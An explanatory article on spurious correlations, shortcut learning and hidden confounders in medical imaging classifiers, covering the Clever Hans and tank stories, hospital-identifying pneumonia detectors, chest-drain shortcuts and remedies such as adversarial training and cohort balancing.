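# Spurious correlations and hidden confounders in safety-critical training data

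## How a network can learn the wrong thing and still pass its test

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the collected data but is not part of the concept the system is meant to learn. A neural network may base its answers on the marker a hospital puts on its X-rays, the ruler a dermatologist lays beside a mole, or a car's current speed, which is a strong clue to what its driver will do next. It will score well as long as the link holds, but the link can vanish once the system is in use. This is a particular problem for anyone who has to certify the system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and for a trained network much of that evidence consists of test scores.

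### Training, testing and scoring

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as "malignant" and "benign". To build one with a neural network, developers collect images and attach the correct answer, called the label, to each one, rather than writing the rules themselves. A training program then compares the network's outputs with the labels, computes a single number for the error, and slightly adjusts each of the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Minimising the average error on the collected examples is called empirical risk minimisation.

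Training doesn't specify which features the developers want the network to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey by Steinmann and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a network that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives labelled pictures, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Most waterbirds in the pictures have water behind them, so a rule based on the background lowers the error, and nothing in training discourages it. When several features would work, training tends to favour the one that is easiest to fit, which researchers call simplicity bias. It also tends to favour an accidental feature when the relevant one is noisier. For example, the appearance of a disease is often a noisier signal than a printed marker.

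Developers check the trained network on images that were not used in training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe the usual three-way split of the data in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Developers fit the weights on a training set, choose settings using a tuning or validation set, and use a test set only for the final score. Zech and colleagues call a test internal when its images are new but come from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external when they come from other hospitals.

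An internal test shows whether the network can handle images it has not seen before. It provides little evidence of how the network will perform on images from other places, because a random split distributes the quirks of the data collection in roughly equal proportion across the training, validation and test sets. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the score therefore stays high through model selection and final evaluation, then drops after deployment.

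Three scores recur in the medical literature. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold that developers set for flagging a case. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is independent of that threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

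### An invented example: the ruler beside the mole

In this example with made-up numbers, a developer collects 500 photographs of malignant moles and 500 of benign ones. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them, so a ruler appears in 400 of the malignant pictures and 100 of the benign ones. A rule that labels a mole malignant if the picture contains a ruler, and benign otherwise, is right for 80% of these images. It is right only 50% of the time in a clinic whose staff photograph half of each class with a ruler.

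| | Malignant, ruler | Malignant, no ruler | Benign, ruler | Benign, no ruler | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected images | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 800 of 1,000 |
| New clinic | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 of 1,000 |

On the collected images, the rule's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 80%, and its AUC is 0.80. If the developer holds back 200 of the images at random as a test set, the rule will get about 160 of them right, so its accuracy on the internal test is also about 80%. In the new clinic, its accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

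The problem gets worse if the network can also use the mole. Suppose the mole's appearance alone gives the right answer 75% of the time in each class, whether or not a ruler lies beside it. When the two cues disagree, the ruler is more likely to be right on the collected data, because its odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the mole's are 3 to 1. The most accurate yes-or-no rule based on both cues therefore always follows the ruler. The mole adds nothing to the accuracy, so training that works correctly on these images can produce a rule that takes no account of the disease. In the new clinic, the mole's appearance would still have given the right answer 75% of the time.

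The ruler is an artefact, a trace of how somebody made or processed the input. Some other artefacts, such as the marks of image compression, can't be seen by eye. The rule based on the ruler is a shortcut, a rule that uses a spurious correlation and works on the test data but not in general. Its errors are easiest to see in a slice, a subset of the data whose members share a describable property. In the slice "malignant, no ruler", the rule misses the cancer in all 100 images, but these images make up only a tenth of the average.

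The ruler does carry real information. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay on a piece of AI folklore, argues that an actual skin-cancer classifier that reportedly reacted to rulers might not perform worse in practice, because dermatologists will keep measuring worrisome moles. If every clinic measured moles by the same habit, the invented rule would also keep its 80% accuracy. But its output would only reflect the doctor's own suspicion, and it would be useless for a mole that nobody had yet suspected.

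### Three origins of a misleading feature

A feature can predict a label without being part of the concept if the feature and the label share a cause. Age raises the risk of heart disease and turns hair grey, so a network that predicts heart disease from portraits can rely on hair colour. Age is a confounder in the strict sense, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate.

The feature can also be an effect of the label. Doctors put broken legs in casts, so a network trained on X-rays from follow-up visits can learn to detect the cast instead of the break. That network will fail on new patients who don't have a cast yet.

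A spurious link can also come from how the data was selected. In the bird survey's example, every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The signature predicts the label perfectly within that dataset but is unrelated to the type of bird elsewhere.

The right remedy depends on where a correlation comes from. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling introduces. Better data collection can remove the signature, but a perfectly representative sample would still contain grey-haired heart patients and swimming ducks. Dealing with confounders in the strict sense is also not enough, because a fracture and a cast can be correlated without sharing a common cause. Causal graphs, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, make these differences exact. Many machine-learning papers nonetheless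 use "confounder" for any misleading feature. Steinmann and colleagues advise against this, and they also point out that whether a feature is misleading depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, a network should rely on the water and ignore the bird.

### Clever Hans, the tanks and the horses

The standard comparison is with Hans, a horse exhibited around 1904 by Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, correctly found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under varied conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was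 reacting to small changes in posture and expression that questioners made unknowingly as his taps approached the right number. Ordinary demonstrations could not reveal this because these cues were always present.

In 1992, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his co-author Stuart Dreyfus told a cautionary tale about machine learning that is probably false. In it, the US Army trained an early neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a fresh set. Someone eventually noticed that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

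*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which disagree on nearly everything. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some versions they were photographed under clouds, and in others in sunshine. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky instead blamed two rolls of film that were developed differently. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to find the source, considered a well-known image collection but rejected it because the 1992 version of the story rules it out.

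Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's own documents describe a processing step that removes overall brightness, which would have prevented the error in the legend. The most likely source of the story is an audience question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, some fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk on a tank-detecting network and suggested that it only told bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever showed this to be true. The link between that talk and Kanal's project is the essay's conjecture, though a reasonable one.

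The essay also argues that dataset bias is real but that the legend exaggerates it, and that people who think it is common should be able to produce real cases. It gives a good one from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose group photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers photographed one box of specimens, and so one class, at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which shows the pixels that drive the output, revealed that it was relying on the bubbles. Dietterich advised, "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". His account is a first-hand recollection and not a published experiment, but it does have a named witness, which the tank story lacks.

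A better-documented case involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test scores. Heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision showed that the older classifier often recognised horses by a source tag in the corner, which appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's decision weakened sharply. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the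 benchmark competition nor its participants had noticed the tags for many years.

The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, although retellings often blame deep learning for this error. But the network did use a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepts only square inputs, so the developers padded the edges of each photograph, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network learned to use that padding as part of its evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, and found it only with a program that sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

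### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

By 2020 this failure had several names, including dataset bias, the tank legend and the Clever Hans effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under the term "shortcut learning", which is still in use. The paper also uses a toy experiment to explain where shortcuts fit among all the rules a network might learn.

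"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the objects were moved elsewhere, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules would have passed the original test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures from the same source, however many, could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

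Overfitting differs from shortcut learning in that an overfitted network has learned details of individual training examples that do not recur in new ones, even new ones from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two by where the learned rule fails. An overfitted rule works on the training set but fails on held-out data, whereas a shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from them. Some people who tell the tank story confuse the two by saying that the network failed on photographs held back from the original batch. That would be overfitting, and the ordinary test would have caught it.

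In the invented mole example, a network that had memorised its training pictures would score 100% on them and about 50% on held-out ones, and any developer would notice the gap. The ruler rule scores 80% on both, so comparing the two scores would not expose it. Testing on ten times as many held-out pictures from the same clinics would only estimate the 80% more precisely.

A large network can both use the ruler for the typical images and memorise the exceptions. Steinmann and colleagues consider oversized models especially prone to this. The network would then score 100% in training and 80% on the internal test. A developer who saw that gap might well diagnose overfitting, apply the standard remedies, and bring the training score down to 80% while the network still relied on the ruler.

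A test can expose the shortcut only if the accidental correlation is missing or different in its data. An external test often provides such data, but not always. If doctors at a second clinic use a ruler just as often, the network will score the same 80% there.

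## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

X-rays from different hospitals differ in many accidental cues at once, so testing a network on X-rays from a new hospital is a demanding check of what it has learned. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. It is the journal version of the paper quoted earlier on how developers split their data. The networks had to flag X-rays with signs of pneumonia, which was far more common in one system's images than in the others'.

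| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | Mean age | X-rays with pneumonia | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63.2 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 | 46.9 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 3,683 | 49.6 | 39 | 1.0% |

The researchers took DenseNet-121, a standard image network with about 7 million weights that had already learned from everyday photographs. They trained one copy on Mount Sinai images, one on NIH images and one on both together. No patient had images in both the training and the test set. The Indiana images played no part in training the pneumonia networks, so they served as an external test for all three. These are the resulting AUCs:

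| Training data | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both, pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer with data only from Mount Sinai and NIH would have reported a score of 0.931 for the network trained on both. The same network scored 0.815 in Indiana, a statistically significant drop. The two networks trained at only one hospital each did significantly worse at the other training hospital than at their own, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana.

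The joint network scored higher on Indiana's X-rays than either single-hospital network. Its score of 0.931 on the combined test set needs explaining, because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of that set and 0.733 on the NIH part.

### Why the pooled score exceeds both of its parts

The AUC compares pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without. When both X-rays come from the same hospital, the network has to detect the disease. In a pooled test set, many pairs have one X-ray from each hospital, and the hospital is a strong clue to which one shows pneumonia.

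Consider a rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. The published counts for the full dataset give the following pairs:

| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Result of the hospital-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
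| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068), or about 0.857.

There is a shortcut to the same number for any score with only two values. Call the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. The rule wins a pair when it flags the diseased case and not the healthy one, which happens with probability Se × Sp. It ties when it flags both or neither, with probability Se × (1 − Sp) + (1 − Se) × Sp. Adding the wins to half the ties gives:

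AUC = (Se + Sp) / 2

For the hospital-only rule, the sensitivity is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, 14,515 of 15,868, or 91.5%. The specificity is the share of the other X-rays that come from NIH, 110,767 of 138,648, or 79.9%. Their average is again 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this rule after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and reported 0.861. They used only the test images, which have a slightly different mix.

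By the same arithmetic, sorting by hospital, plus modest skill within each hospital, is enough to account for almost all of the joint network's reported AUC of 0.931. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and did as well as the joint network within each hospital, would have an AUC of 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.929.

That doesn't prove the network worked this way. The single-hospital networks also scored higher on the pooled set than on either part, and they could not have learned that the two hospitals differ in prevalence. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker in visible ways. For example, fluid around the lungs appears in 46.1% of its X-rays and 11.9% of NIH's. Some of the easy pairs may therefore have been easy for medical reasons.

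A doctor at Mount Sinai is right to expect more pneumonia, but a hospital's prevalence does not help the tool rank patients within that hospital, because adding the same amount to all their scores does not change their order. The effect is visible when the threshold is set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases on each test set. The joint network then correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia on the pooled set, but 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at each of NIH and Indiana.

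### How an X-ray gives away its origin

Zech and colleagues trained another network to test whether the hospital could be identified from the images. The network was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

One clue was the small metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark the patient's left or right side. Its appearance differs between hospitals, and heatmaps showed that it strongly influenced the network's decisions. But cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and checked which regions the network could use to identify the source as NIH with at least 95% certainty. An average of 35.7 regions per image met that threshold, and no image had fewer than 21. Each region in the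 last layer of such a network also draws on the area around it, so this count somewhat overstates how local the evidence is. The researchers suspected that the network was detecting differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. In a test on portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified all 5,805 taken on inpatient wards and all 449 taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia prevalence was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a network could use where an X-ray was taken as a clue to the diagnosis.

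The researchers found the explanation only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and these images also carried distinctive text. Although the inversion was easy to see, nobody had recorded it as a variable to check.

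### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether a model that can recognise a hospital also uses it to diagnose pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts from the same two hospitals. Each had 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and 10,000 NIH patients, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and equal prevalence in men and women. By design, the cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table, the hospital-only column applies the formula above to each cohort, and the last two columns show the published AUCs.

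| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only rule | Internal test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The two tests rank the five networks in opposite orders. A developer who chose by internal score would pick the network that did worst in Indiana. The balanced network had the lowest internal score and was the only one whose internal score was not significantly higher than its external score.

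This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the skew raised the internal score whichever hospital had the extra cases. Sicker patients at Mount Sinai can't explain the rise when NIH had nearly all the pneumonia. The severely skewed cohorts are close to a dataset in which all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, as in some early COVID-19 collections.

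The fall in the Indiana scores is less certain than the rise in the internal ones. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the Mount Sinai severe one. The researchers acknowledge that so few cases may also have hidden real drops in the single-hospital comparisons.

They name other limits too. Most Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana ones came from outpatients. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports, while a program labelled Mount Sinai's and counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Zech and colleagues tested the program on 122 reports and found that it caught 34 of the 41 that mentioned pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81. Part of the 34.2% may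 therefore reflect the labelling method. Most importantly, without more detail on the patients, the researchers could not work out which differences between the hospitals had biased the networks.

### Training a network to ignore the view

Balancing the cohorts worked, but it discards data. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) tried to keep the data and train the network not to use one cue, the direction of the X-ray beam.

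The X-ray beam usually enters a standing patient through the back. When a patient is too ill to leave the bed, staff use a portable scanner and the beam enters through the front. Front-entry images therefore usually show more disease. But in CheXpert, the Stanford dataset used for training, pneumonia was less common in front-entry images (2.1%) than in back-entry ones (3.9%). A network that learned this pattern could make mistakes at another hospital.

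The method pits two networks against each other. The classifier gives each X-ray a pneumonia score. A small second network, the adversary, sees only that score and tries to guess the view. The researchers first train each network separately. They then alternate between improving the adversary and adjusting the classifier to minimise this quantity:

classifier's error on pneumonia − adversary's error on view

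Training rewards the classifier for detecting pneumonia correctly and for producing a score from which the adversary cannot predict the view. If training succeeds, the score carries no information about the view.

Janizek and colleagues compared this with standard training and three older corrections. The external test used MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Boston.

| Method | Internal AUC | External AUC |
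|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View added as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Discarding images until prevalence matched | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Resampling images by view and diagnosis | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training raised the external test score by 0.036 and lowered the internal score by 0.044, so an internal test alone would have made it look harmful. Matching removed 77,117 images, 35% of the training set, which may explain its poor result.

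The drop in internal performance makes sense because removing the view discards information that helps prediction at that hospital. The paper calls the view a confounder, but in its own causal graph the view is partly an effect of the disease, because sicker patients get the portable scanner. Whether to adjust for a variable such as view or hospital depends on its place in the causal graph.

The adversary can also test whether a network actually uses a cue that it could detect. Networks trained to identify view and sex from the X-rays did so almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.0 and 0.9997. The adversary could predict the view well above chance from the standard classifier's pneumonia score alone, but not the sex. Pneumonia was about equally common in men and women in this dataset, so knowing the sex gave the classifier no advantage. Heatmaps could not show whether the classifier used the view,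 because pixels all over the image, including the lungs, helped to identify it.

The method has an obvious limit. Somebody must have recorded the view for every training image, and must have suspected that it mattered.

### Reusing features from a cleaner task

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tried a remedy that does not require the developer to know how the training data are skewed. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital. The task was to recognise congestive heart failure, and the possible shortcuts included age, sex, body mass index and pacemakers.

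The training sets were deliberately given an extreme skew. In one, every patient with heart failure was in the older half of the cohort and every patient without it was in the younger half. In the test set of 111 patients, age and heart failure were unrelated. With sex as the shortcut instead of age, the AUC fell from 0.81 when the training data were unskewed to 0.66 when they were skewed. In similar experiments on pneumonia, it fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. A skew towards pacemakers caused no drop, though few patients had one.

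The remedy has three steps:

1. Train the network on the large public X-ray datasets.
2. Train all its layers to recognise pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia is unrelated to the shortcut.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and train that layer on the skewed heart-failure data.

The last layer can only recombine features the network already has. If those features describe fluid in the lungs and not the patient's age, the last layer can learn little from the age skew in the data. On the age-skewed data, the AUC rose from 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92).

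Jabbour and colleagues then tested what happens when the pneumonia data are not clean. They blurred each image with one of two filters and linked the choice of filter to the diagnosis. The remedy still helped when the link between filter and pneumonia in the second step was weak, but most of the benefit disappeared when the link was strong and the filter was easy to detect. So the developer doesn't need to know the skew in the heart-failure data, but does need a related task that is largely free of it. Checking that a task meets this condition still requires a record of the attribute. The researchers also tested only one shortcut at a time, while data from real hospitals contain many.

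### What current models encode

Newer work confirms that networks can still easily identify where an X-ray came from. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to tell apart four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. They took 100,000 images from each and converted them all to the same size and file format. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their best network reached 99.28% on images cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out, and 98.96% when only the heart and lung tissue was visible. Accuracy was still about 88.6% with only white outlines of the organs on a black background. Blacking out markers is therefore not enough to hide an image's source. Dack and Dai consider it possible that the result for outlines partly reflects differences between the patients.

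Those networks were trained to identify the source of each image. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network that someone else has already trained on a very large image collection. They leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for each image. The question is whether those embeddings reveal the hospital even though the model wasn't trained to identify it.

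*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 public models, including RAD-DINO, which was built for chest X-rays, and the vision component of MedGemma. The researchers fitted linear classifiers to the models' embeddings of X-rays from a collection spanning 79 sites. On average, the classifiers identified which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner for 85.7% of images, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. They identified which of 37 institutions an image came from 46.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution. At least with a linear classifier, the manufacturer is therefore easy to recover from the embeddings, but the institution is only partly recoverable.

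A model can encode a cue without relying on it, as the example of patient sex showed. There is less evidence on reliance, and it mostly concerns cues other than the hospital. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, built a classifier on DINOv3, a frozen foundation model trained on ordinary photographs. Their method splits the evidence for each diagnosis into a few parts that add up exactly to the classifier's output, then checks whether any part varies with a recorded acquisition variable. On the NIH chest X-rays, it identified the view as a real shortcut. All those images come from one institution, so the experiment could not show whether the diagnoses would depend on the hospital.

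*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) found a related problem in a collapsed-lung classifier built on another foundation model, MedImageInsight. The classifier's scores were calibrated differently for patients with and without a chest drain. The paper treats a shortcut as a difference in disease prevalence between groups, similar to the one between Mount Sinai and NIH, and corrects the scores separately for each group.

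Differences between hospitals can be difficult even to measure. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) looks for traces of the site in OpenI, a public collection without explicit hospital labels. It uses two metadata fields as proxies but does not treat them as verified sites. Such a test can detect a difference between hospitals only if the proxy correlates with it.

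## Chest drains, hip fractures and other traces of hospital routine

Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain through the chest wall to let out the air trapped around the lung. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in hospital archives show patients who already have a drain, so a network can score well by finding the drain.

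Such a network would be least reliable for the patients who need it most, those with a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed. Doctors insert a drain only after they have found the problem, so these patients don't have one, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

### A detector that works best on treated patients

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They used Zech's reproduction of a well-known published classifier, a DenseNet-121 network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

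| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Share of flagged images that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | not reported |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

At a threshold that correctly labels half of the X-rays without pneumothorax as negative, the network misses about 1 in 100 treated cases and 15 in 100 untreated ones. The paper reports that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain, so the overall score mostly reflects the treated cases.

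That 80% is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC must be the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, this gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, instead of the reported 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit better, and treated cases would still be the majority. The NIH test set used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) has drains in 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images, or 63%.

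The gap between the groups doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain. Untreated pneumothoraces can be small, and radiologists often miss them too, so the images without drains may have been harder. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Slicing Through Bias*. They trained networks on the NIH images and on CheXpert, and found that the networks gave higher pneumothorax scores when a drain was present. In CheXpert, this was true even for patients who had no pneumothorax, whose higher scores can't be explained by its size.

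### Hidden stratification and three ways to find it

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains subsets of cases that nobody has recognised or labelled, and a model may do much worse on some of them than its overall score suggests. A shortcut is one possible cause, but the cases may also be rare, badly labelled or hard to see.

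One way to look for such subsets is schema completion, in which experts decide in advance which finer subclasses matter and add them to the schema, the list of labels used for the test images. The researchers did this for a hip-fracture detector from Adelaide with an AUC of 0.994. The detector caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of the cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Schema completion lets a professional body agree on subclasses before anyone builds a model. However, it is expensive and can't reveal a subclass that the experts didn't think of. The list may also go out of date if a new treatment leaves a new mark on the images.

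In error auditing, a clinician compares the cases the model got right with those it got wrong and looks for a pattern, which is how the radiologist found the drains. Only the suspicious subset then needs labels. But the method depends on what the clinician notices, and a rare subset may produce too few errors to stand out, even if those errors are dangerous.

The third approach, which the paper calls algorithmic measurement, leaves the first search to a program. The researchers used k-means clustering, which divides items into k groups so that each item is close to the centre of its group. The procedure had four steps:

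1. Take all the test images in one class and extract the numbers that the network computes for each just before its final output.
2. Sort the images into two, three, four and five clusters based on these numbers.
3. For each of these sortings, take the clusters with more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

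If the method works, a hidden subset should be much more common in one of the final two clusters than in the other. The researchers checked this for subsets they already knew about, in medical images and in CIFAR-100, a benchmark of everyday pictures.

| Class | Hidden subset | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (NIH) | Chest drains | 17% | 84% | 80% |
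| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | Bears | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| Outdoor scenes (CIFAR-100) | Forests | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| Household objects (CIFAR-100) | Lamps | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Abnormal bones (MURA) | Metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bones (MURA) | Degenerative joint disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Clustering clearly separated the images with drains from those without, but it failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUC there was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. This gap was wider than the one between pneumothoraces with and without drains, yet the two clusters contained nearly the same share of each subset. Clustering can separate only subsets that the network's features already distinguish, so a developer can't treat a failure to find a weak subset as evidence that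 none exists.

Even for drains, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew what to count. A developer who didn't know this would have to look through both clusters and notice the tubes. Later slice discovery algorithms refine the search, but someone still has to interpret the results.

### Predicting hip fractures from hospital records

Radiologists can see a drain on an X-ray, but other traces of hospital routine are much less obvious. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. They also had records of five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital-process variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a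 priority.

The researchers could predict all of these variables from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order. They then compared how well different kinds of information predicted a fracture, using only variables that staff would know when they took the X-ray:

| Information used | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
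| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient variables | 0.79 |
| Hospital-process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 |
| All three | 0.91 |

The process variables predicted fractures better than the X-ray did, and adding the image didn't improve the predictions. This is possible because staff act on what they already suspect. A patient who has fallen and can't stand may go to a different department than a patient with chronic pain, and so be X-rayed on a different scanner.

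To find out whether the image model was detecting fractures or these circumstances, the researchers changed the test set but not the model. They kept all 207 X-rays with a fracture and paired each with an X-ray without a fracture, from a patient who was as similar as possible on a given set of variables. Once the two groups match on scanner and priority, for example, recognising the scanner or the urgency no longer helps the model predict fractures.

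| Test set | X-rays | AUC of image model |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Random X-rays without fracture | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

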